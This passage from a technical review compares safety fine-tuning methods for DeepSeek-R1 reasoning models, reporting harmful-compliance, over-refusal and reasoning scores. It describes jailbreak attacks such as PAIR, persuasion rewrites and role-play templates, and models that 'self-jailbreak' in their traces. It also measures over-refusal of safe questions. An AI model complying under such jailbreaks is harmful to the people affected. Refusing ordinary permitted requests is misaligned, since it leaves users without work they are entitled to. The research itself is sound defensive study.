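| R1-32B, AltTrain | 0 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 78.0 | 187 |

AltTrain greatly increases the number of right decisions for all three models, so it does more than make them refuse everything. SafeChain barely changes their decisions, as the explanation based on the order of steps predicts. AltTrain's serious drawback is that R1-7B, which answered every safe XSTest question before training, refused almost a third of them afterwards.

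On undisguised requests, AltTrain and STAR-1 perform equally well on R1-7B, while AltTrain does clearly better on R1-8B and slightly better on R1-32B. STAR-1's harm figures on R1-32B match averages that the paper reports elsewhere for five runs with random sampling, whereas the other rows come from one run without it. AltTrain still does better when both methods use random sampling. It also lowers compliance under jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, though by less in some cases.

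The lead over STAR-1 depends heavily on how the judge defines harm. The R1-Act paper (In et al.) scored responses to the same three sets of harmful requests twice. One model judged whether each response complied, and GPT-4o judged whether it was unsafe.

| Average over three harmful sets | Complied: R1-Act | Complied: STAR-1 | Unsafe: R1-Act | Unsafe: STAR-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-7B | 17.1% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 11.0% |
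| R1-8B | 9.8% | 17.5% | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| R1-14B | 11.1% | 18.7% | 7.0% | 6.1% |

R1-Act has the better result in every row on compliance and the worse result in every row on safety. This is probably because a response can engage with a harmful request without giving harmful help. For example, when asked for geographical details to make an earthquake hoax convincing to people in Japan, the STAR-1 version of R1-7B decided to explain the country's real seismic risks. The compliance judge in the AltTrain paper was told to count any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, even if it was inaccurate or irrelevant. AltTrain's short stop produces clean refusals, which score well under this rule. Using Llama Guard as the judge, Wang, Tu and colleagues found only 1.0% of their R1-7B's StrongReject responses unsafe, compared with the 9.0% compliance in the table above. So AltTrain refuses more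 consistently than STAR-1, but it may not be safer.

The reasoning results are mostly reassuring. R1-8B and R1-32B gained about two points, which is within the noise from AIME. R1-7B lost 3.1 points, which seems less likely to be noise because it solved about 12 fewer of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. When the researchers gave each model three attempts at a smaller set of mathematics problems, R1-7B's average barely changed after AltTrain (from 78.4 to 78.3), R1-8B's rose by 3.2 points and R1-32B's fell by 2.1. Averages for question answering and Chinese exam questions changed by little more than a point.

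The AltTrain tests cut off AIME outputs at 8,000 tokens, which could hide some of the harm that safety training does to reasoning. A training method that shortens traces lets more of them finish before the cut-off, and this can make up for worse reasoning. Without safety training, R1-32B solved only 14 of the 30 problems in the AltTrain tests, compared with 22 in tests by Wang, Tu and colleagues. STAR-1 training raised the score from 14 to 17 in the AltTrain tests but lowered it from 22 to 20 in the other tests.

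### The same step as an inserted cue

If the models only need a reminder to think about harm, training shouldn't be necessary. In and colleagues tested this by adapting intention analysis, a 2024 prompting method that has a model examine the user's intent before it responds. They made two versions. One puts the instruction in the user's message, as the R1-Act prompt does, and adds that the model should not comply if the request is harmful. The other inserts a cue at the start of the trace, with a sentence about first considering whether the instruction is harmful, followed by "If it is harmful, I will not respond to the user."

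With either version, the models' average rate of harmful compliance was still substantial and well above AltTrain's. The published comparison is a chart without exact figures, but the R1-Act results show how large the gap between prompting and training can be. On StrongReject, R1-8B complied with 75.7% of requests when untrained, 49.2% with the prompt and 4.2% after training, as scored by the same judge. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 89.6%, 52.8% and 21.2%.

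The inserted cue can fail, as it did when s1-3B, a small reasoning model from a different project, was asked for a sexist email about a female colleague. The trace opened with the inserted promise not to respond if the request was harmful, then described sexist content as inappropriate, possibly harassment, and "unethical and illegal". It then cited the user's request for the email and included a statement that the model would write a sample without condoning such behaviour.

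Mao and colleagues found this self-jailbreak in most of the unsafe outputs they analysed. The R1-Act explanation does not fit this well, because the model had written down its safety judgement, so the knowledge was plainly active. The model lacked a dependable link from that judgement to its decision. Training on the format gives it about 900 examples in which "harmful" leads straight to a stop, whereas an inserted cue only gives it a rule to follow.

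In the published failures of the trained R1-7B, the harm assessment itself is wrong. The model classified a question about making and storing chlorine gas at home "purely for educational purposes" as not harmful, and answered it. It classified a question about killing a Python process as potentially harmful, and refused. In both cases the rest of the trace followed the assessment. Three published failures are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a trained format is only as reliable as the model's harm assessment.

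### Removing one step at a time

In et al. retrained R1-7B and R1-8B on traces with one step missing, and once on traces with the fixed closing sentence reworded. In each cell below, the first number is for R1-7B and the second is for R1-8B. The harmful-compliance figures are averages over two sets of plain requests and four sets of jailbreaks, so they are not comparable with those in the earlier table.

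| Training traces | Harmful compliance (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 82.2 / 83.5 | 0 / 0.4 | 72.6 / 58.1 |
| Full AltTrain format | 14.3 / 4.8 | 31.6 / 14.0 | 69.5 / 59.8 |
| No problem understanding | 1.7 / 1.6 | 20.4 / 14.0 | 70.5 / 56.3 |
| No harm assessment | 31.5 / 15.6 | 18.8 / 19.8 | 71.5 / 59.4 |
| No conditional reasoning | 8.5 / 4.1 | 45.2 / 18.0 | 64.7 / 59.3 |
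| Closing sentence reworded | 12.5 / 5.6 | 20.4 / 10.4 | 68.3 / 59.9 |

The researchers conclude that every step is essential. The table supports this only in part.

Removing the harm assessment from the training traces more than doubled harmful compliance on R1-7B and more than tripled it on R1-8B. But models trained on traces that only restate the request were still far safer than the untrained ones. They achieved about three-quarters of the full reduction in harmful compliance on R1-7B and 86% of it on R1-8B, so most of the safety gain doesn't require a written judgement of harm.

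The case for the problem-understanding step is weaker. The researchers added it because they thought omitting the usual opening would disrupt the model's reasoning. Removing it lowered R1-8B's score by 3.5 points but raised R1-7B's by one point. R1-7B did better on all three measures without the step, and its harmful compliance fell from 14.3% to 1.7%. This may be because the restatement usually begins with something like "Okay, so I need to", which treats the task as accepted before the model has assessed it. That explanation would fit Ri and colleagues' finding that the decision is mostly in place early in the trace.

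Rewording the sentence without changing its meaning lowered R1-7B's over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, a difference of 28 questions out of 250, which gives a rough idea of how much these numbers vary by accident. Removing the problem-understanding step lowered over-refusal by exactly the same amount, so that improvement may have nothing to do with the step. Using Llama-3.1-70B instead of GPT-4o to write the assessments also lowered R1-7B's over-refusal, to 23.6%, but roughly doubled R1-8B's harmful compliance, from 4.8% to 9.4%. The drop from 14.3% to 1.7% is much larger than any of these accidental changes in harmful compliance.

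### How many harmless examples

The mix of requests affects the results more than any of the steps does. In and colleagues varied the number of harmless examples in the 1,000-example set and, in a separate experiment, trained on a set of 3,000. The first number in each cell is again for R1-7B and the second for R1-8B.

| Harmless examples | Harmful compliance (%) | Harmless refused (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
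| 0 | 2.3 / 1.6 | 84.4 / 84.8 |
| 10 | 5.6 / 2.1 | 78.0 / 52.0 |
| 50 | 11.2 / 3.7 | 51.6 / 25.2 |
| 100 (standard set) | 14.3 / 4.8 | 31.6 / 14.0 |
| 500 | 73.4 / 73.8 | 2.0 / 0.8 |
| Unstated (3,000-example set) | 10.4 / 4.7 | 2.4 / 2.4 |

Without harmless examples, every training trace ended in a stop, and the models refused more than 84% of the safe XSTest questions. STAR-1 also contains only harmful requests, but after training on it, the same researchers measured over-refusal of only 30.0% on R1-7B and 21.2% on R1-8B. STAR-1's traces are longer and reason about the particular request, which probably makes models less likely to learn to refuse automatically.

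With 500 harmless examples, nearly all the safety gain disappeared, and the models fulfilled almost three-quarters of the harmful requests. A shortage of harmful examples can't explain this, because a set of only 500 examples in total had brought harmful compliance down to 7.2% on R1-7B and 4.6% on R1-8B. The result is also hard to reconcile with the original diagnosis. If a model recognises harm almost perfectly, and the format makes it state its judgement and act on it, an even mix of examples should work well. The paper gives only the overall rates, so it is unclear whether these models wrote "not harmful" about harmful requests or stopped acting on their own assessments.

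The lengths of the examples may partly explain this. The stopping sentence is about a dozen tokens, so nearly all of the 114 tokens that conditional reasoning averages must come from the harmless examples. That implies roughly 1,000 tokens for each harmless example and 65 for each harmful one, so the harmless tenth of the standard set already supplies about two-thirds of its text. With 500 harmless examples, harmless examples would supply at least 90%. If every token counts equally in training, as is usual, most of the model's training would teach it to carry on as R1 does.

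Wang, Tu and colleagues also added harmless examples and saw no such collapse. They had GPT-4o rewrite STAR-1's harmful requests into harmless ones with a similar structure, and DeepSeek-R1 write traces and answers for them. Adding up to 915 of these to the 1,000 harmful examples raised the share of XSTest questions that the models answered from 68.9% to 78.1%, averaged over two models, which still left over-refusal at about 22%. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell only from 94.0% to 90.3%. Two differences from AltTrain could explain why safety held up better. STAR-1's harmful examples are much longer, so the harmless ones don't outweigh them. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones also show the model how the two differ, which random everyday requests do not.

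AltTrain's 3,000-example set sharply cut over-refusal, to 2.4% on both models (6 questions out of 250), and left harmful compliance no higher than with the standard set. The reasoning averages, 70.5 for R1-7B and 58.7 for R1-8B, were close to the standard set's. These are the best results in the paper, and the researchers attribute them to the greater variety of requests.

But they do not report how many of the 3,000 requests were harmless. If they kept the nine-to-one ratio, 300 were harmless, and the improvement could come from that number as easily as from variety. If they raised the harmless share, the result would be harder to reconcile with the collapse at 500. The models may also have benefited from more training, since tripling the examples triples the updates if the number of passes stays the same. Training one model on 900 harmful and 300 harmless requests, and another on 2,700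 harmful and 300 harmless, would help separate these explanations.

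## How much safety reasoning the training examples need

AltTrain's harm assessment is a single sentence, while a STAR-1 trace runs to several paragraphs, but training on either dataset makes the R1 models refuse most plain harmful requests. The datasets also contain different requests, so comparing them can't show how much reasoning an example needs. Zhang, Loye and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran a more controlled comparison in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They fine-tuned four models on sets of 1,000 safe responses to prompts from one pool, and varied the reasoning before the refusal.

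### Six kinds of safe response

To build the pool, they combined 200 harmful questions from HarmBench with 20 hand-written jailbreak templates, which gives 4,000 prompts. They then collected six kinds of response:

- Copied traces are what DeepSeek-R1 wrote with no special instructions.
- Reminder traces come from R1 after an instruction to watch for illegal or unethical risks.
- Improved traces come from R1 after a stricter instruction to refuse harmful requests immediately, without considering other ways to fulfil them, and to begin the answer with "Sorry".
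- Short traces come from GPT-4o, which had to consider possible harm but keep its reasoning brief.
- Template traces, also from GPT-4o, go through eight categories of harm, such as threats, self-harm and privacy, and mark each one yes or no.
- Empty traces contain nothing, and the same one-line refusal always follows.

ReasoningShield, a classifier that checks both reasoning traces and answers, filtered out unsafe responses. To limit over-refusal, the researchers added 100 safe XSTest questions, with R1's traces and answers, to every training set.

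They tested the models on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, first as written and then under two attacks. PAP rewrites a request as a persuasive appeal. PAIR uses a second language model to write a jailbreak, get feedback on the target's response and try again, here up to three times. They used Llama Guard to judge the responses. Each request accounts for two percentage points, so small gaps between formats mean little.

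The table gives the results for R1-7B. Length is the average number of tokens in a response to a harmful prompt, and reasoning is the average score on two mathematics tests and one programming test.

| Training traces | Length | Plain (%) | PAP (%) | PAIR (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | – | 60 | 64 | 66 | 0.8 | 58.4 |
| Copied | 566 | 20 | 40 | 54 | 2.7 | 58.8 |
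| Reminder | 435 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 5.3 | 58.6 |
| Improved | 397 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 6.7 | 58.9 |
| Short | 155 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 12.0 | 59.7 |
| Template | 176 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 10.7 | 57.4 |
| Empty | 17 | 62 | 64 | 64 | 10.0 | 58.4 |

### Why copying safe traces helped little

Every copied response had passed a safety filter, yet training on them barely protected R1-7B against PAIR. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 search the traces for five risky patterns:

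- Lack of safety awareness: the trace never recognises that the request is harmful.
- Strong vacillation: the trace recognises the harm but wavers over whether to fulfil the harmful request itself.
- Weak vacillation: the trace rejects the harmful request but considers going along with its harmless framing, such as a persona or a required output format.
- Harmful additions: the trace gives away useful details while discussing the request.
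- Inconsistency: the trace and the answer reach different conclusions.

In one example of weak vacillation, R1 responds to a prompt about hiring a hitman that demands two replies, one from GPT and one from an unhinged character named Hackerman. R1's trace rules out real instructions and then works out how to keep both characters convincing. The trace contains nothing that would help anyone hire a hitman, so a safety filter has no basis for removing it. Filtering reduced most of the other patterns, but the share of traces with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%.

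The researchers then trained R1-7B on three sets of 250 examples. Removing every pattern except weak vacillation from the filtered data brought no improvement. Removing weak vacillation as well cut harmful compliance from 45% to 21%.

This is good evidence that weak vacillation does damage. Dropping those traces probably also dropped many role-play prompts, but that alone should have made the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The experiment doesn't show that the other patterns are harmless, though. Removing the other risky traces probably made weak vacillation an even larger share of the training set, which could have cancelled out a real gain.

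A model that learns to play along with a jailbreak's framing already complies with part of the jailbreak. In the training examples, R1 was capable enough to stay in character without providing harmful information, but a 7B model that copies this habit may not be.

Only 6.6% of the original responses, about 264 out of 4,000, were free of all five patterns, so filtering out the rest would waste nearly all of the data. Changing R1's instructions worked better. Averaged over the four models, the success rate of PAIR attacks was 63% after training on copied traces and 13% after training on improved ones.

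Hesitation in a reasoning trace may be harmless if the trace later corrects it. *AdvChain* (2025) trains models on traces that hesitate and then return to the right decision, and reports much less over-refusal than with conventional safety training. The R1-7B model it trained lost about two points on AIME and one on a programming test. In weak vacillation, by contrast, the trace never fully drops the jailbreak's framing.

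### Short traces and checklists

Short and template traces worked about as well as improved ones and are less than half as long. Each cell below lists harmful compliance (averaged over plain requests, PAP and PAIR), over-refusal and the reasoning average, in that order.

| Training traces | R1-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 60.0 / 2.6 / 47.2 | 60.0 / 2.7 / 80.0 | 52.0 / 2.0 / 73.5 |
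| Copied | 36.0 / 1.3 / 45.1 | 58.0 / 2.7 / 79.1 | 31.3 / 0.7 / 73.0 |
| Improved | 6.0 / 5.3 / 41.9 | 6.7 / 10.7 / 76.6 | 3.3 / 7.3 / 73.4 |
| Short | 6.0 / 6.7 / 42.8 | 12.7 / 6.0 / 77.0 | 1.3 / 2.7 / 75.3 |
| Template | 7.3 / 6.0 / 45.3 | 2.7 / 14.7 / 79.0 | 2.7 / 6.0 / 74.8 |
| Empty | 34.7 / 2.0 / 44.3 | 1.3 / 4.0 / 66.8 | 26.7 / 3.3 / 54.4 |

No format is best in every case. Template traces have the lowest average harmful compliance, at 4.2% over all four models, but also the highest over-refusal of the three good formats. Zhang and colleagues compared the traces and found that all three formats contain an analysis of the problem, a check against a policy and then a decision. The improved traces also include other readings of the request, for example that the user is just curious, but this rarely changes the decision.

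Which model writes the traces matters more than how long they are. R1-7B's average harmful compliance rose from 6.7% to 14.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the improved traces instead of R1, and from 7.3% to 14.7% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the short ones instead of GPT-4o. R1 wrote the long traces and GPT-4o the short ones, so comparing the two sets does not isolate the effect of length.

The template version of R1-7B fulfilled 6 of the 50 plain requests but none of the same requests under attack. All the harmful training prompts had jailbreak templates around them, so the model may have learned to treat an elaborate prompt as a warning sign. If so, some of its resistance to PAP and PAIR comes from recognising jailbreaks rather than judging the request.

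The over-refusal rates are probably too low, because the 150 test questions and the 100 harmless training questions both come from XSTest. The STAR-1 version of R1-7B, which had never trained on questions of this kind, refused 34.0% of the same 150 questions. When Zhang and colleagues left out the 100 harmless examples, average harmful compliance fell to between 1.3% and 2.0%, but over-refusal rose as high as 54.7%. AltTrain, by In and colleagues, showed the same trade-off.

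### Empty traces

R1-7B was no safer after training on empty traces, and it refused more harmless questions. This is surprising, because forcing the same model to skip its thinking at run time makes it refuse nearly all StrongReject prompts. The published examples suggest that the training didn't make R1-7B skip its thinking often enough. The trained model leaves the trace empty and refuses when it identifies a request as harmful, but otherwise it starts an ordinary trace and may go on to comply.

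The lengths of the examples may explain the failure. A harmful example with an empty trace is 17 tokens long, while a harmless one averages 1,428. The 100 harmless examples therefore make up about 89% of the training text, close to the proportion at which AltTrain's safety gain collapsed. R1-7B also already tends to refuse after an empty trace, so nearly everything new it can learn from a harmful example comes from one token, the marker that closes the thinking.

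Fine-tuning on the same data reduced Qwen3-14B's average harmful compliance to 1.3%. Unlike the R1 models, Qwen3-14B had already learned the format. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba kept an empty thinking block in the examples that taught its models to answer without thinking. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) adds that the Qwen3 models up to 14B acquired this mode from larger ones. Fine-tuning could therefore rely on an existing mode and train Qwen3-14B to use it for harmful requests. It must also have taught the model to refuse, because Mao and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B with thinking off still gave harmful answers to about a third of WildJailbreak requests.

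This safety came with large losses in capability. Qwen3-14B's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, fell from 63.9 to 25.9. The model may have begun to skip its thinking on programming problems too, but any skipping must have been selective, because its AIME score stayed at 80.8, which would be hard to achieve without thinking. R1-32B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 92.2 to 52.2, while its programming score rose slightly. Counting how often each model left its trace empty on each test would show whether skipped thinking is the cause.

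### DirectRefusal and the safety tax

In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues had already tried a format with almost no reasoning. Their dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each of 1,000 harmful questions adapted from BeaverTails with the trace "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal. It has no harmless examples. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a Qwen chat model, on DirectRefusal and compared this with training it on 1,000 harmful examples from SafeChain.

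| Model | Harmful answers (%) | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Reasoning average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 |
| With SafeChain | 30.8 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 |
| With DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 |

Training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, although the test was easier because its questions also came from BeaverTails. But the model became worse at reasoning than the chat model it was built on. Huang and colleagues named this loss of reasoning ability from safety training the "safety tax".

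When In and colleagues trained the R1 models on DirectRefusal, the training hurt most of them far less. Each cell gives the figures before and after training. Harmful compliance is averaged over the plain requests and jailbreaks that they used for AltTrain.

| Model | Harmful compliance (%) | Harmless refused (%) | HumanEval (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-1.5B | 69.8 → 7.5 | 2.0 → 72.4 | 42.7 → 43.9 |
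| R1-7B | 82.2 → 6.8 | 0 → 29.2 | 77.4 → 31.1 |
| R1-8B | 83.5 → 10.6 | 0.4 → 18.8 | 66.5 → 64.6 |
| R1-14B | 78.8 → 11.5 | 0.8 → 14.8 | 83.5 → 81.1 |
| R1-32B | 82.5 → 6.7 | 0 → 15.6 | 80.5 → 84.8 |

R1-7B went from solving 127 of the 164 programming problems to solving 51, but no other model lost more than four, so the drop can't be a general effect of one-sentence traces. Over-refusal was a more consistent side effect. DirectRefusal's trace states a refusal without giving a reason, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) similarly found that training on statements of refusal increased wrongful refusals in language models from the Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama families. Training them only on the reasons for refusing gave the lowest rate of wrongful refusals at comparable safety.

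On R1-7B, empty traces did nothing, while DirectRefusal removed most harmful compliance with traces that seem to differ by only a single sentence. That sentence may well help, because it replaces the model's usual opening with several tokens that all point towards refusal, whereas an empty trace changes only one token. But the absence of harmless examples could matter just as much, because nothing in DirectRefusal teaches the model to carry on thinking. The training prompts also differed, with plain questions in DirectRefusal and jailbreaks in the Tsinghua data. Separating these causes would require training R1-7B on each kind of trace with the same prompts and the same harmless examples.

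### What determines the size of the tax

How the model is trained seems to matter at least as much as the traces. Huang and colleagues updated all the weights with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Zhang and colleagues tried several rates on R1-7B and got the best balance with a rate one-tenth as large, 5 × 10⁻⁶. Higher rates markedly reduced reasoning ability.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept DirectRefusal and changed how training alters the weights. LoRA, the technique behind AltTrain's small add-on matrices, freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A:

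W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

Here α is a scaling constant, and the rank r limits the number of independent directions in the change. Full fine-tuning of R1-14B changed most layers in roughly 40 to 100 effective directions. With r = 1, LoRA made R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B about as safe on plain harmful requests as full fine-tuning did, and their reasoning stayed close to the original level. R1-7B improved slightly across the tests, including programming. Its collapse could therefore have been avoided with the same data in the AltTrain tests, where In and colleagues used rank 16 and changed more parts of the network.

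Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, argue that safety traces from another source harm a model's reasoning because they shift it away from its own way of writing. To avoid this, they have the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. They fully fine-tuned s1.1-7B, whose reasoning average was 57.8 before safety training, on the original and rewritten versions of three datasets.

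| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| R1-Act | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 |

The safety scores barely changed, so rewriting clearly helps. But it also replaces one sentence, repeated 1,000 times, with many different ones. This variety could explain much of the benefit, since DirectRefusal and R1-Act, which rely on fixed sentences, gained the most, while STAR-1, whose traces already vary, gained little. The training method also matters a lot. Full fine-tuning on the R1-Act dataset lowered s1.1-7B's score by 36.7 points, whereas In and colleagues, using LoRA and a lower learning rate, saw losses of at most a few points on the R1 models.

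Xie and colleagues also trained separate versions of s1.1-7B on ten examples from each dataset. Ten from DirectRefusal raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, and ten from STAR-1 raised it to 98.2%, so a model evidently needs very little data to start refusing. But the DirectRefusal version also refused 48% of the safe XSTest questions, and the STAR-1 version refused 70%. For R1-Act, over-refusal was 56% with ten harmful examples and 19% with the full set, which includes 100 harmless requests.

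*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests why short traces can be enough. The researchers compared a small Qwen3 model's next-token probabilities with and without a safety instruction on 500 harmful requests. The two differed most in the first ten tokens, and the gap shrank after about the thirtieth. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token of an example equally, so with a long trace, most of the training goes to tokens that have little to do with the decision.

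Their method has the model write its own response y to each request. A frozen copy of the model, which also sees a safety instruction, then supplies target probabilities for every token:

loss = ∑ₜ D(p_copy(· | instruction, request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_model(· | request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Where they already agree, the loss is close to zero and the weights hardly change. For harmless requests, the copy sees an instruction to be helpful instead. Across five models, this training gave a reasoning average 3.0 points higher, and a combined score for safety and over-refusal 4.0 points higher, than ordinary fine-tuning on the models' own safe responses. On R1-8B, the reasoning average fell only from 73.0 to 71.8.

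## One opening sentence about safety, trained in or inserted

If a refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of the trace, a training example may not need any safety reasoning after its opening. Jeung and colleagues tested this in May 2025 with SafePath, which starts the trace with the eight tokens of "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest to the model. They trained R1-7B and R1-8B to start with this sentence and also inserted it into the original models' traces, so the paper compares a trained format and an inserted cue with the same wording.

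### Training on eight tokens

A training example for a harmful request contains the request, taken from WildJailbreak, the marker that opens the thinking, and the safety sentence. It ends there, without a closing marker, refusal or answer. The loss covers only the safety sentence's eight tokens.

The training set can also include mathematics problems with correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. These are ordinary fine-tuning examples, meant to preserve the model's reasoning.

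The training uses little data and time. Jeung and colleagues trained R1-7B on 400 harmful requests and no mathematics problems, in 100 steps of four examples each, which took 4.1 minutes. They trained R1-8B on 40 harmful requests and 40 mathematics problems, in 20 steps, which took 1.5 minutes. They report that this is 124 times faster than DirectRefusal on R1-7B and 296 times faster on R1-8B.

Those ratios mostly reflect when they chose to stop training. They ran DirectRefusal for 10,000 steps, although Huang and colleagues' original dataset has only 1,000 examples. On R1-7B, one step took about 3.1 seconds for DirectRefusal and 2.5 seconds for SafePath, so training on only eight tokens saves little time per step. The more interesting result is that SafePath needs so few steps.

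Even fewer harmful examples may be enough. Jeung and colleagues varied the share of harmful examples in R1-8B's training mix and found that eight of them (64 trained tokens in total) substantially reduced harmful answers on BeaverTails. Raising the share from 10% to 100% made little further difference to harm or to accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

This complicates the explanation suggested earlier for AltTrain's collapse, that long harmless examples outweigh short harmful ones. R1's solutions to mathematics problems often run to thousands of tokens, so they must have made up nearly all of R1-8B's training text. The safety gain still survived, possibly because mathematics problems look nothing like harmful requests. AltTrain's harmless examples were everyday requests, which are closer to harmful ones, and they taught the model to carry on after the same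 kind of opening.

### The same sentence, trained and inserted

The table compares the two versions on plain harmful requests and on three reasoning tests. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions. Lower is better in the first two columns of figures, and higher is better in the rest.

| Model and version | StrongReject (%) | BeaverTails (%) | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
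| R1-7B, unchanged | 49.2 | 41.4 | 46.7 | 54.6 | 94.8 |
| R1-7B, trained | 10.4 | 12.7 | 46.7 | 51.0 | 94.4 |
| R1-7B, inserted | 14.8 | 22.1 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 94.6 |
| R1-8B, unchanged | 37.3 | 36.2 | 53.3 | 44.4 | 90.4 |
| R1-8B, trained | 0.0 | 7.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 84.0 |
| R1-8B, inserted | 9.8 | 20.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 | 80.6 |

Both versions make the models much safer, and training works better than insertion. The StrongReject figures are rough because Jeung and colleagues used only 60 of its prompts, with GPT-4o scoring the responses on the original rubric. The gap on StrongReject between the two versions of R1-7B equals less than three prompts. On BeaverTails, where they used 1,000 samples and a different judge, the trained versions lead by 9.4 and 13.0 points, which is unlikely to be chance.

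It isn't obvious why training should help more. An inserted sentence appears in every trace, whereas a trained model can fail to write it. When the trained model does write it, both versions continue from exactly the same text:

- inserted: P_old(rest of trace, answer | request, s₁ … s₈)
- trained: P_new(rest of trace, answer | request, s₁ … s₈)

Here the s's are the tokens of the sentence, P_old uses the original weights, and P_new uses the trained ones. Both versions condition on the same text, so the trained version's lead must come from a change in what the model writes after the sentence, even though the loss was not applied directly to that later text. Training on those eight tokens evidently made the model more cautious in general. The inserted version therefore gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of the words themselves.

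Two other groups have tested SafePath and got very different results. Yang and colleagues ran both versions on three models, with Llama Guard as the judge. Each cell gives the harmful-compliance rate on StrongReject, then on AdvBench.

| Model | Unchanged | Trained | Inserted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-7B | 49.2 / 50.3 | 6.4 / 2.7 | 24.6 / 14.6 |
| R1-8B | 37.3 / 35.0 | 2.6 / 8.1 | 10.5 / 9.0 |
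| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 / 1.2 | 1.9 / 1.4 | 0.3 / 0.4 |

On the R1 models, this confirms the original result, including that training the sentence in works better than inserting it. (The StrongReject rates for the unchanged models match the original paper's to the decimal, which is odd because the two groups describe different judges.) On Qwen3-8B, which already refused nearly all of these requests, inserting the sentence worked slightly better than training it in.

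Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, trained SafePath into three smaller Qwen3 models and found little effect. StrongReject harm went from 66.5% to 60.1% on the 0.6B model, from 36.1% to 36.4% on the 1.7B model and from 8.3% to 7.4% on the 4B model. Results on HarmBench and WildJailbreak changed by less than 2 points, and average reasoning scores by less than 1.5 points.

The most likely explanation is that these models barely learned the sentence. Lee and colleagues trained every method with LoRA on part of the attention layers, while Yang and colleagues list all the weights of the 7B and 8B models as trained. LoRA usually needs larger steps, or more of them, than full fine-tuning. If Lee and colleagues kept SafePath's original 20 to 100 steps, the weights may hardly have changed. LoRA can still work in this setup, because DirectRefusal, also trained with LoRA, cut StrongReject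 harm on the 0.6B model to 11.8% in the same tests. Counting how often the SafePath models wrote the sentence would show whether they had learned it, but the published results include only harm, over-refusal and reasoning scores.

Jeung and colleagues also compared the trained version of SafePath with three methods designed for ordinary chat models, using R1-8B. One of these, Circuit Breakers, disrupts the model's internal activations when they resemble those behind harmful text. It cut the StrongReject score to 1.7% but raised the BeaverTails figure from 36.2% to 62.2%. The results may conflict because the two tests are scored differently. StrongReject's rubric gives a low score to a harmful answer that is vague or incoherent, while the classifier used for BeaverTails may still flag it. If so, Circuit Breakers made the answers less useful to an attacker without making the model refuse. SafePath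 did well on both tests, so its gain probably doesn't depend on this difference in scoring.

### The cost to mathematics

Jeung and colleagues describe SafePath as preserving reasoning ability. That is about right for R1-7B, but R1-8B got worse at mathematics. Its MATH500 score fell by 6.4 points (32 of 500 problems) with the trained sentence and by 9.8 points (49 problems) with the inserted one. Its score on GPQA, a science benchmark, rose in both cases, so its average stayed close to the original despite the loss in mathematics.

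Yang and colleagues also found that inserting the sentence lowered R1-8B's MATH500 score, from 75.2 to 67.4, while R1-7B lost only one point. Two groups have therefore found that the same eight tokens lower R1-8B's score on this test by between 8 and 10 points and barely change R1-7B's.

With the sentence inserted, R1-8B finished MATH500 in 2,572 seconds instead of 3,694, so it probably wrote much shorter solutions, which may explain its loss. R1-7B took slightly longer with the sentence than without it. The trained R1-8B didn't speed up, so its smaller loss must have another cause.

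The two groups also report different results on general knowledge. Jeung and colleagues found that training left scores unchanged on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Yang and colleagues found that training lowered R1-8B's score from 69.9 to 58.2 and R1-7B's from 63.5 to 58.2. Jeung and colleagues used a standard evaluation program that normally compares the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the model write a trace. If they kept that setting, their test could not have detected any damage the opening safety sentence does to the trace.

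### Compared with removing the thinking

Jiang and colleagues tested ZeroThink and LessThink only on harmful requests, so they did not measure how much reasoning ability was lost. Jeung and colleagues tested both methods and the inserted sentence on five R1 models. In each cell below, the first number is the average score on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH500, and the second is the average harm figure for StrongReject and BeaverTails.

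| Model | Normal thinking | ZeroThink | LessThink | Inserted sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-1.5B | 52.2 / 55.0 | 37.0 / 6.9 | 37.8 / 34.8 | 49.5 / 38.9 |
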